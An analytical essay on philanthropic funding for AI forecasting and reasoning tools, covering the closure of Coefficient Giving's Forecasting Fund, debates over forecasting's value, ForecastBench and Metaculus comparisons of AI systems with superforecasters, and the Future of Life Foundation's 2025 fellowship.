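Coefficient Giving originally set a deadline of 30 January 2026, then moved it to 6 February. It stopped accepting applications on 7 February. On 25 February, it announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It said it would still evaluate the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced. The fund became inactive on 30 March.

Someone who applied late, on 6 February, could expect a reply between 20 March and 3 April, when the fund was closing or had already closed. People who applied before 1 December were in the first round of reviews and may have received decisions before the wind-down notice.

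Coefficient Giving's pages on the call and the fund omit the number of applicants, the winning proposals, the amounts awarded and the reason the fund closed. Without the number of grants, outsiders cannot tell whether "fewer" meant fifteen projects or two. The foundation's grantmakers often predict the results of grants when they approve them. Publishing those predictions for this call, along with the list of grants, would let outsiders check the projects and the foundation's judgment.

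Coefficient Giving says that it continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, but does not say which grants count as key. Some applicants could also use the foundation's rolling call for programs and events, which CSDE, a University of Washington research center, advertised in March 2026. CSDE's listing, *Coefficient Giving* (2026), included forecasting and AI for epistemics among the topics. The call could fund a fellowship or workshop about reasoning tools, but it was not designed to fund a team for two years to build such a tool.

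Nuño Sempere, who writes a newsletter about forecasting, reported that a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed. Only paying subscribers can read his account of the program's end in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026).

The closure has several plausible explanations. The foundation may have wanted forecasting grants to compete directly with other AI grants, which would fit with the move to an AI fund. It may have concluded that AI companies would soon produce excellent forecasters without its help, as it had predicted in the call. Or it may have been disappointed with the results of earlier grants. The public record does not strongly support any one of these explanations over the others, so the closure is poor evidence that the funded projects failed.

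### Did forecasting deserve the money?

Some skilled forecasters have strongly criticized forecasting grants. When Open Philanthropy announced its forecasting program in 2024, one experienced forecaster commented that most of its forecasting grants seemed much less valuable than its AI safety grants, and that the platforms it funded had little visible impact for the money. Another commenter suspected that people liked forecasting because it was a fun game, and asked whether any senior officials were reading the forecasts. A third replied that forecasting for governments should be very different from forecasting on public sites, with questions that are private and often boring.

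The first commenter was most enthusiastic about AI products for forecasting and reasoning, which the foundation later asked for in its call. The call therefore partly addressed the objections of 2024. But the commenter also worried that even very accurate AI would fail to convince people whose beliefs were tied to their status or social group.

Marcus Abramovitch argued against funding forecasting in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026). He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction site, for about a year and had made a five-figure profit on another site. He published the post after the Forecasting Fund had closed, so it cannot have caused the closure.

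Abramovitch's main complaint was that forecasters had started with a tool and gone looking for problems to solve with it. He estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. After that much spending, he expected to see important decisions that had clearly improved. Donors to animal welfare could point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and donors to malaria charities to about 200,000 lives saved. He accepted that it can make sense to fund long shots in the hope of a rare big success, but argued that a funder who does this must stop when the successes don't come.

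#### How much money was there?

The $100 million figure is uncertain. Abramovitch wrote that the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization, had received millions, but he accepted a correction from someone at the center, who said that it had not and that most of its income came from clients. Open Philanthropy lists a $200,000 grant to the center for workshops with UK policymakers. Abramovitch's claim that FRI received tens of millions is closer to the record. Open Philanthropy lists $10.08 million for FRI in addition to the $6.3 million in grants already mentioned, for a total of about $16.4 million.

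Another commenter guessed that donors focused on AI and the long-term future spend perhaps $10 million a year on forecasting, even on a generous definition. At $10–16 million a year, reaching $100 million would take six to ten years. This is possible only if spending was that high well before the dedicated program began. The argument does not depend on the exact total, though, because even $30 million should probably have produced some visible benefits.

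#### Is there evidence of better decisions?

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, responded in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026), disclosing his stake in the outcome. He said that FRI's work had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and that FRI had advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential. He also pointed to citations in newspapers and policy reports, which are evidence that people noticed the research but not that it changed their decisions.

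Rosenberg's clearest public example involves Coefficient Giving. In an FRI tournament, forecasters predicted that AI models would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. He says this partly inspired the foundation to launch a funding call for better benchmarks. However, the foundation had funded FRI and was already unusually interested in forecasts, so the example is weak evidence about whether a skeptical minister would listen to them.

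FRI has mainly shared its confidential case studies with its funders and let them judge the impact. This is better than no review, but funders have an incentive to believe their grants worked. An independent reviewer who signed a confidentiality agreement could interview the decision-makers and report only a general verdict. Rosenberg said that most attempts to evaluate think tanks and similar research had disappointed him, and that he wanted FRI to do better.

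Influence can also be harmful. One critic noted that superforecasters in FRI's tournament had put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 1%, which the critic considered far too low. If AI companies relied on such people, their safety policies might get worse. Rosenberg replied that FRI's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cybersecurity risks, where superforecasters and specialists had so far tended to agree. That agreement makes the advice less worrying but also less valuable, since a company could have got a similar answer from the specialists.

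The best evidence on how forecasts affect decisions would come from an experiment. An economist who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, said in the same discussion that she was planning a randomized trial of this. She already uses forecasts when designing her own experiments, which is a modest example of forecasts informing decisions. Detecting a smaller effect takes more participants, so a good forecast of the effect can prevent a study that is too small to be useful or wastefully large.

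#### Did the money go to the wrong projects?

Several people who defended forecasting agreed that funders had spent badly. The Swift Centre's representative thought too much had gone to platforms and research and too little to helping institutions use forecasts. The Centre was advising a UK minister's team on a central policy, and organizations pay for its work. Paying clients are better evidence of demand than website traffic, though they do not prove the advice improved anything.

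A forecaster at the center complained that Coefficient Giving had favored established organizations over smaller and stranger projects. The open call could have helped with this, because an unknown applicant needed only a few hours and 300 words to be considered. Now that it has closed, the foundation may depend more on organizations it already knows.

A staff member at Founders Pledge, which has also made forecasting grants, questioned the value of greater precision and argued that no important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. Many of the benefits come from making the forecast, which forces people to write a clear question, explain their reasoning and discover where they disagree. If so, an AI forecaster that returns only a probability would leave out the most useful part. On this view, tools that break down questions or help people build models seem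 more promising, even if they add little to accuracy.

The same person also thought it was too early to judge whether the work had been useful. This is certainly true of the call, since a project that started in April 2026 would finish between October 2026 and April 2028, and its effects on decisions might take longer to appear. The argument is weaker for older grants, such as the $5.5 million Metaculus received in 2022.

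#### What should forecasting compete with?

One critic said that little of Rosenberg's defense would remain without the parts about AI. The critic argued that if FRI's work is a kind of AI safety work, it should have to compete with other AI safety grants, which is a much higher standard. In the discussion under Abramovitch's post, Rosenberg largely agreed. He said most of FRI's funding had gone to AI-related projects and people should judge FRI mainly on those. He thought measuring AI's progress and risks deserved a place alongside technical safety research and policy work.

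Moving forecasting grants into an AI fund puts this comparison into practice. Another commenter welcomed the change because grantmakers would presumably judge forecasting by the same criteria as the fund's other grants. But the change could make it harder for general reasoning tools to get funding. A fact-checker for health officials might have been a good candidate for a fund devoted to forecasting and reasoning, but it would be an odd fit for a fund about AI. Abramovitch was also happy to see the Forecasting Fund close, but he did not expect Coefficient Giving's forecasting grants to fall below $5 million in 2026 or 2027.

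## What the forecasting grants delivered

Since the winners of Coefficient Giving's call are not public, the best evidence comes from the foundation's earlier grants for AI forecasting, which have had more time to produce results. Over half of that money paid for tests of how well AI forecasts. In these tests, the best AI systems are now roughly as good as expert human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The grants funded much of the testing, but they probably contributed little to the improvement in AI forecasting.

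### Which projects had grants

Three of the grants came from an Open Philanthropy call for tests of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. Metaculus received $532,400 for a series of contests between language models and humans, according to Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments*. FutureSearch received $606,600 for a free public test of how well models forecast geopolitical events, according to Open Philanthropy's *FutureSearch Benchmark for Language Model Forecasting*. FRI received $100,000 to work on a forecasting benchmark with Jacob Steinhardt's lab. This was probably ForecastBench, although Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark* does not name it.

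| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch | Benchmark on geopolitical events | $606,600 |
| Metaculus | Tournaments between AI and humans | $532,400 |
| FRI | Forecasting benchmark | $100,000 |
| Mantic | More accurate AI forecasts, and their use in AI governance | $610,000 |
| FutureSearch | Automatic question writing | $356,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,205,000** |

Open Philanthropy classified the three benchmark grants as work on AI risk. Only the last two grants in the table came from its forecasting program. Open Philanthropy at one point reported that the program had made 31 grants totaling more than $44 million, and these two account for about 2% of that total.

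Some general grants may also have helped. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Platform Development 2024* describes $2.75 million for the Metaculus website. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* says FRI's $10.08 million was for research on forecasting methods, existential risk and early warning signs. FRI could have spent part of this on ForecastBench, but the public descriptions do not show how much.

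Coefficient Giving's call cited SquiggleAI, from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, only as an example of existing work, which is not evidence of a grant. Someone deciding whether to buy air filters for a school might describe the problem to SquiggleAI in ordinary language and get a program that multiplies the number of pupils by a range for the sick days each would avoid. The user can then inspect and change the assumptions. Forecasting tournaments do not measure this benefit. A better test would be whether people who use SquiggleAI make better estimates or find their mistakes sooner.

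The call also cited academic papers by Schoenegger, Halawi and their colleagues as existing work. Academics have since built more forecasting systems. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) claimed the best results on ForecastBench for a system that keeps a probability alongside a written summary of the evidence. None of these projects is among the grants in the table.

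### How ForecastBench works

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. FRI takes half from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Software generates the other half, the "dataset" questions, from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. A market question might be whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and a dataset question might be whether a share price will be higher in a month.

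A language model's training data may include the answer to an old question. ForecastBench avoids this by using only questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, says this removes the risk of contamination from training data.

Tests on past questions are faster because researchers do not have to wait for events, but they are easier to get wrong. Even if the model was trained before the event, its search tool may find an article that reveals the outcome. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed that its system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) points out that this comparison used two rounds that had already resolved. The system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live test,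 but it had only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices, not superforecasters. An earlier system appeared to beat the Metaculus crowd on 177 past questions, but an informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

ForecastBench has a different difficulty, which is that the superforecasters and the latest models have answered entirely different questions. FRI therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. For market questions, it subtracts the market's own squared error on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the market gives an event 70%, a forecaster gives it 80%, and it happens. The forecaster's adjusted score is

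(0.8 − 1)² − (0.7 − 1)² = 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05.

A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. If the event had not happened, the score would have been 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15.

Since March 2026, FRI has mainly published results on an easier-to-read scale it calls the Brier Index. A score of 100% means perfect foresight, and a forecaster who answers 50% every time scores 50%, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions.

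The human data in the comparison is small and old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters made forecasts once, in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have resolved.

### Parity with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that superforecasters still had a clear lead in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in the sample. Models had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had fallen from second to 22nd on the leaderboard in a year. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the remaining gap at 0.017, or about a year of progress, and projected parity for November 2026.

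In July 2026, four months before that date, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system came from the startup Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

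"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The data are consistent with equality, but also with a modest advantage for either side. The case for parity is weaker for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, which had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16.

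The results were stronger for particular types of question. Seventeen AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on FRI's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. This is less surprising because software can look up a long data series and calculate how often something happened before. Cassi's system was also the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often require judgment about unusual events.

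#### Are the models copying the market?

Participants see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A model could do fairly well by repeating that price, and FRI had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was given.

Dominus tested how much the price helps. FRI's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so the models' changes to it lowered the score slightly. The superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

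Most AI entries therefore seem to add little or no information to the market price, while the best one adds about as much as the superforecasters did. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly worse than the market, and that none was significantly better after correcting for the number of entries tested. This test is harsh because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the price FRI showed participants.

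Without the correction, both Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat even the newer price. Dominus argues that both results should count because other people had singled out these forecasters before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters but less so for Cassi's system, which FRI singled out for its position on the same leaderboard. When many systems compete, the winner has probably had some luck, so its results on later questions would be better evidence.

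#### Is the human baseline fair?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity claim mainly because the superforecasters' results are two years old and because the superforecasters worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and Good Judgment cites research in which teams consistently beat individuals. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its description of the study's limits is largely fair. FRI itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

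Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better. For example, they gave a September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance when market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The test covered few decisions, because the Federal Reserve normally makes eight a year and the test began with November 2024.

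### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which humans and AI answer the same questions at nearly the same time. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions in the spring 2026 season. The topics ranged from petrol prices to whether OpenAI would file to go public. Some questions asked for a number or a choice from several options instead of yes or no.

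Metaculus chose 99 of the questions at random, with some scheduling constraints, for a team of ten "Pros", people with excellent records on the site who also explain their reasoning well. The Pros had three days for each question and could talk to each other. The bots had the last 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked ten bots for the opposing team based on their results on other questions, so that no bot was selected for getting lucky on the questions the Pros answered.

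Each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, or an average for numerical questions. If an event happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability).

Suppose the Pros give an event a 90% chance and the bots give it 80%. The bots score −11.8 if it happens and +69.3 if it doesn't, because they gave that outcome 20% and the Pros gave it 10%. A team can therefore win most questions and still lose overall if it is sometimes confidently wrong.

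| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The bots would score about −20 if they gave 57% to outcomes the Pros gave 70%, and about −1.25 if they gave those outcomes 69%. After four seasons with no clear improvement relative to the Pros, the bots went from clearly worse to almost level in less than a year. The Pros scored better on 64% of the spring 2026 questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger.

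Individually, nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot, although Metaculus considers this comparison less reliable than the one between teams. The bot team did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on the other two types, but these samples were too small for firm conclusions.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found a similar pattern when it tested models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models appeared to beat the human crowd but were still significantly worse than the experts. A year later, a few top superforecasters told the blogger Scott Alexander that they were no longer sure they could beat the bots (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten).

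### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest that anyone can enter. It lasts about four months, and participants earn more the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth, so it helps to update quickly. Mantic's bot finished eighth in the summer 2025 cup, the first bot to reach the top ten. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI won for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

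The winner, Texas resident Jeffrey Liang, said he built his bot in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The number of entrants probably exaggerates the strength of the competition. In the spring 2026 cup, only 54 of about 1,130 participants forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, according to Metaculus. A bot that used a standard prompt came 33rd, which is less impressive if the effective competition was closer to 54 people than 1,130. A bot can also answer every question and check the news all night, which most human participants don't have time to do. This is useful to anyone who wants forecasts, but it is different from having better judgment about a particular event.

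Three AIs finishing in the top five is less likely to be luck than one doing so. But the entrants may not be the world's best forecasters, and one season is not enough to show that AI would usually win.

### What the tests do not cover

These results mostly concern events a few weeks or months away, but many decisions about AI or pandemics depend on what will happen in several years. A forecaster at Mantic told the Hindustan Times that human judgment is still better at these longer-range forecasts, although nobody has tested this rigorously because good AI forecasters are too new. The difficulty of testing it is partly unavoidable, because today's models will be obsolete before anyone can score their forecasts about 2031.

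ForecastBench also contains only yes-or-no questions, and Dominus found that half of its market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Those prices imply that the answer is already nearly certain, but a minister is more likely to want help with questions on which informed people disagree.

Neither benchmark tests forecasts that use an organization's private information. A company might ask whether its new product will be ready by June, and the best evidence might be in its staff's messages. Metaculus found no published test of this kind and suspects that AI could do notably worse on such questions, since developers mostly train models on public data.

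Coefficient Giving predicted that leading general models might reach superforecaster level before 2030. Cassi's success does not quite confirm this, because its system uses special forecasting software. Metaculus made a simple projection that bots with only a basic prompt would overtake the Pros around June 2027. If that is roughly right, the foundation was correct about the direction but too cautious about the date.

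While applications were open, FRI projected parity for late 2026, so any general-purpose forecaster funded through the call was likely to be out of date before a two-year grant ended.

### Who made AI forecasts more accurate?

Much of the improvement came from better general-purpose models. Since 2024, Metaculus has run bots on different models with roughly the same prompt, which makes it easier to separate the model's contribution. On its scale, which scores forecasters relative to others on the same questions, the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, both general-purpose OpenAI models, was about 16 points.

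The rest came largely from *scaffolding*, the software around a model that searches for information, makes several forecasts and combines them. In spring 2025, scaffolding seemed to make little difference, and a basic Metaculus bot came second out of 96. Metaculus found that by autumn 2025, the top five scaffolded bots were beating their basic counterpart by 5 to 11 points per question. In spring 2026, the best basic bot came 18th out of 173.

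Metaculus says basic models improved by about 0.9 points a month, or about 8 points over nine months. If scaffolding went from adding nothing to adding 5 to 11 points in the same period, better models account for 42% to 62% of the combined gain. This is a crude estimate that mixes results from different tournaments, and it may give scaffolding too much credit because newer models have become better at using it.

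Companies and hobbyists that received none of the grants in the table built many of the best systems. Cassi leads on ForecastBench, and hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament. Grantees also did well, with Mantic coming fourth in that tournament and FutureSearch fifth in the September cup. Mantic's grant was for improving AI forecasts, so it may have contributed to the company's results. The FutureSearch grants paid for a benchmark and question writing, which could have helped its forecaster only indirectly.

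The Metaculus tournaments may also have made bots better by giving developers regular feedback and prizes. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) puts the prizes at $175,000 a year. In one survey, 54% of participants said a fast, two-week version of the tournament was valuable for improving their bots. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate to help cover participants' model costs, according to Metaculus (2026).

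Developers would have had strong reasons to improve their bots even without the tournaments. The Hindustan Times reported that one of the developers behind the startup Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A trader with an accurate bot gets both feedback and money from the market, so grants probably improved accuracy only slightly.

Grants probably made a larger difference to what the public knows about accuracy. A company that sells forecasts has an incentive to publish only its best results. Its customers benefit from an independent test, but each would prefer someone else to pay for it. The $532,400 for Metaculus and $100,000 for FRI look like good value if they helped replace doubtful tests on past events with live ones. Coefficient Giving and the Foresight Institute also funded Metaculus' review of what makes bots accurate, which other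 developers can use for free.

### AI as an assistant to human forecasters

Many institutions will want a person to remain responsible for a forecast, so it matters whether AI makes human forecasters more accurate. In a 991-participant experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, a GPT-4 Turbo assistant improved people's accuracy by 24–28%, according to Metaculus's summary.

This is a large effect, but GPT-4 Turbo is far weaker than current models, and a person could plausibly correct many of its mistakes. If today's best systems are as accurate as experts, an ordinary user might make a forecast worse by overruling the system.

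A useful experiment would give the same questions to unaided people, an AI system, and people who can see the system's forecasts. If the AI did as well alone as with people, they would not be adding accuracy. They might still be needed to choose the questions, supply private information or explain the answer to a minister. The experiment should also include expert forecasters, since a tool that helps beginners avoid obvious errors may do little for people who rarely make them.

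Expert forecasters already work with AI. The Mantic forecaster who spoke to the Hindustan Times treats his company's AI like another professional, and Good Judgment uses AI from question generation to report writing but keeps humans involved in all its client work. This complicates comparisons between humans and AI. Metaculus notes that its Pros use language models too, so the bots may have nearly caught up with experts who had AI help. In its new superforecaster round, FRI will have to either ban AI and measure a way of working that some experts have abandoned, or allow it and lose the purely human baseline.

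### Use in important decisions

People have begun to use AI forecasts outside tournaments. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, publishes forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of human experts. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lets readers compare the probabilities and read the AI systems' reasoning. The forecasts could inform public debate, but their publication is not evidence that they have changed anyone's decisions.

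The clearest evidence that people act on the forecasts comes from trading. FutureSearch bets on Kalshi when its AI disagrees with the market, and its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September 2026. Startups also sell forecasts to hedge funds and governments, according to the Hindustan Times. The newspaper gives no example of a decision that a forecast changed, though governments could be using forecasts for the kind of decision Coefficient Giving cares about. Mantic's grant included work on AI governance, but Open Philanthropy gives no details of the results.

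Lower prices could lead to wider use. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A health ministry that might have commissioned one forecast about whether a disease will spread could instead get forecasts for every region and every plausible response, updated each morning.

Price was not the only obstacle. Metaculus lists several reasons why companies' internal prediction markets failed, including the difficulty of writing good questions, the time needed to maintain the markets and the social disruption they caused. AI can write questions and does not need prizes to take part, but its forecasts can still embarrass managers, for example by giving a favorite project a 20% chance of finishing on time.

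Metaculus now thinks the main bottleneck is turning forecasts into useful products, and says it is not yet clear which products will succeed. It suggests, among other things, a decision log in which an organization records each decision, the forecast that informed it and what happened next. Funders that pay for a trial in a ministry or company could require such a log, including a note of what decision-makers had planned to do before they saw the forecast.

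## How the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship worked

The forecasting grants went mainly to organizations that already had a product or a research program. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) wanted to reach people who might have only a rough idea for a tool. It thought many people had never had time to take the possibilities seriously, so it offered to pay some of them to do so for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025.

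The Future of Life Foundation called the program "somewhere between a research fellowship and a startup incubator". A research fellow can succeed by discovering that an idea doesn't work, but an incubator aims to produce a new organization. If a fellow spent ten weeks on an AI mediator and learned that nobody would trust it, the result would be useful to know but awkward to present to potential funders.

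### The call and the selection

FLF's call asked for tools that would help people keep track of what is happening, make decisions they stand behind, and coordinate with others. It was much less specific than the call Coefficient Giving published later that year, and a fellow could have proposed almost anything from a fact-checker to software for negotiating treaties. This freedom suits an exploratory program, but it makes the results hard to compare because there is no common test for tools that different. A funder choosing between them has to rely heavily on judgment.

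The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) told readers of the forum LessWrong that it wanted "researchers and builders". Its job listing, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, was aimed at a wider group that included entrepreneurs and people early in their careers. FLF advertised the position as a full-time contract open to people anywhere in the world. The shared office was in the San Francisco Bay Area, but FLF listed the work as "hybrid", which suggests fellows did not have to be there all the time.

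The timetable probably affected who could take part. Applications closed on 9 June and the program began on 14 July, so FLF had five weeks to choose fellows, who then had even less time to arrange leave or travel. That is much easier for a freelancer than for someone with a three-month notice period. The program ended on 3 October, after many universities had begun their autumn terms, which would have been inconvenient for lecturers and students.

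One fellow, Vaughn Tan, had a background quite unlike a typical startup founder's. Tan (2025) listed affiliations in *Confidence Interval* with the Singapore government's Centre for Strategic Futures and the UCL School of Management, as well as a company. Tan's project was a tool to help college students turn thin arguments into well-developed ones. An open call for commercial software might not have attracted someone with this background, though one fellow is little evidence about the rest of the cohort.

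The size of the cohort is less certain than the dates or the stipends. Longterm Wiki's count of 30 is plausible for a program of this kind, but the number of applicants would matter more for judging how selective the program was.

### From exploring to presenting

The plan was for fellows to explore and discuss possible applications, then produce roadmaps and prototypes before the final presentations to funders.

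FLF's fellows spent part of their 12 weeks exploring ideas, which left less time for building. A fellow who took three weeks to choose a project and one week to prepare the presentation would have had eight weeks for everything else. OpenAI's public-deliberation teams had 14 weeks between selection and final report, and they had already proposed something specific in their applications.

FLF offered fellows expert guidance but did not specify how much. By contrast, fellows in the Pivotal Research Fellowship, a nine-week AI safety program in London, meet an external mentor every week and get weekly help from a research manager with project scope, obstacles and career plans. A fixed schedule helps people who might otherwise spend a month on the wrong problem. It may be less useful to experienced founders, who mostly need introductions to potential users.

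PIBBSS, another AI safety program, used written reports to keep fellows on track. Its *Retrospective* on the 2023 fellowship describes reports at the start, middle and end, in which fellows set out their goal, plan, theory of change and progress. The reports also included a *pre-mortem*, in which fellows imagined that their project had failed and tried to explain why. PIBBSS believed the reports had improved the fellows' research, although it was judging its own program.

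Reports like these would be especially valuable in an incubator. A funder who sees only the final demo can't tell whether the fellow started with the right idea or dropped two bad ones after talking to users. A fellow who dropped bad ideas may be the better one to fund, since most new projects need to change direction at some point. Publishing the pre-mortems would also make it acceptable for fellows to discuss weaknesses they might otherwise leave out of a pitch.

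### The people behind the program

Two FLF staff members had experience relevant to the fellowship. Ben Goldhaber, who worked on incubating new organizations, had directed FAR.AI's AI safety research hub, FAR.Labs, until early 2025, according to the nonprofit's profile, *Ben Goldhaber*. Oliver Sourbut, who worked on finding and developing ambitious ideas for FLF, had previously modeled and evaluated the risk of losing control of AI at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Oliver Sourbut (Oly)*. He was also interested in improving collective intelligence and managing a world with many interacting AI systems, which fits the fellowship's emphasis on coordination.

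Both also had ties to other organizations in this small field. Goldhaber was on the board of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which makes SquiggleAI, and Sourbut had worked with Forethought on its design sketches. Such connections are useful to fellows, who need advice from people who have built similar tools and introductions to potential funders. But they can also let a few people with similar views influence which tools seem important, who gets to build them and whether the results look good.

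The same concern applies to FLF, which was one of the funders in the audience and had an incentive to think it had chosen its fellows well. Inviting other funders was a sensible check. A stronger one would be to have someone with no connection to FLF assess the projects before anyone decided on further funding.

### What the fellowship cost

The stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 came to about $2,100 to $4,200 a week, or roughly $108,000 to $217,000 a year. This was enough for many researchers to live on in an expensive city, but a senior engineer at a large AI company would probably have taken a pay cut to join.

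The stipend cost of each project depends on how many fellows worked on it. The calculation below is based on 30 fellows, whose stipends would total $750,000 to $1.5 million.

| Number of projects | Cost per project at the lowest stipend | Cost per project at the highest stipend |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (everyone works alone) | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 20 | $37,500 | $75,000 |
| 15 (everyone works in pairs) | $50,000 | $100,000 |

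These figures exclude the office, the organizers' salaries and any payments to advisers. Even so, a project probably cost less than most of the grants Coefficient Giving planned to make, but several times more than a typical small grant from the Cosmos Institute.

The price looks reasonable if the fellowship helps funders choose better projects. Suppose that a full grant costs $500,000 and that one team in ten would build something that important decision-makers use. A funder that relies on proposals alone would then pay $5 million for each success. Now suppose that it first pays 30 people $37,500 each to try out their ideas, which costs $1.125 million, and then gives full grants to the best five, which costs another $2.5 million. It has spent $3.625 million in total, so to do as well as before it needs an average of 0.725 successes from the five grants, because

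$3.625 million ÷ $5 million = 0.725.

The trial pays for itself if it raises the success rate of the chosen teams from 10% to 14.5%. If the office, staff and advisers doubled the cost of the trial, the rate would have to reach 19%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a fellowship doesn't have to be very good at identifying winners to be worthwhile, as long as it is better at it than reading proposals.

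### What 12 weeks can test

In twelve weeks, funders can learn a lot about the fellows, including whether they finish things, listen to users and work well with a co-founder. Funders can also see whether the basic technology works. For example, they don't need a year-long study to reject a fact-checking tool that invents sources in every demonstration.

Small trials can also show whether users understand a tool and what annoys them about it. Tan pushed students to make value judgments themselves while AI helped with other work, and reported in *Designing AI tools that support critical thinking* that they "went from vague proposals to sharp arguments in two hours". This is encouraging, and a good use of a short program. To find out how much the tool contributed, a researcher would have to compare these students with others who spent the same two hours with a teacher or an ordinary chatbot,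 using a grader who didn't know which group wrote each argument.

Tan then looked for educational institutions to pilot the tool. A fellowship of this length can't take such a project much further. A pilot that began with the autumn term would still have been running when the fellowship ended, and learning whether students argued better after they stopped using the tool would have taken even longer.

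Small trials can be misleading even when they are well designed. If 20 people compare a new tool with an old one that is equally good, and each person's preference is a coin toss, at least 14 will prefer the new tool about 6% of the time. If 30 fellows each ran such a trial on a tool that was no better than the old one, one or two of them could expect a result like this from luck alone, and their results would be among the most impressive presented.

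Forecasting tools are harder to test because their predictions can't be scored until the outcomes are known. A fellow who finished a prototype at the end of the sixth week would have six weeks left to score it, so the test could include only questions that resolved by early October. Testing on past questions would be faster, but the answers might leak to the tool.

Fellows in a short program learn least about whether governments and large companies will adopt their tools. An official may like a prototype in August but need months to get the software approved, check its security and find a decision to try it on. A fellow could still get useful evidence by asking the official to commit data and two hours of staff time each week. Agreeing to that is a much better sign than saying the demo was interesting.

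### After the fellowship

FLF said that "in some cases" it would be excited to keep supporting fellows or to help them start organizations. It set no target for either, so there is no agreed standard for how many continuing projects would have been a success. Pivotal, by comparison, offers strong projects up to six months of further funding, mentorship and office space, which is almost three times as long as its main program and long enough to run a proper pilot.

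A bridge of this kind matters because grant decisions are slow. Coefficient Giving's call was an obvious place for fellows to apply, and its final deadline was about four months after the fellowship ended. But someone who applied on 30 November could expect a reply between 11 and 25 January. By then the fellowship had been over for more than three months, and a fellow without savings might have taken another job.

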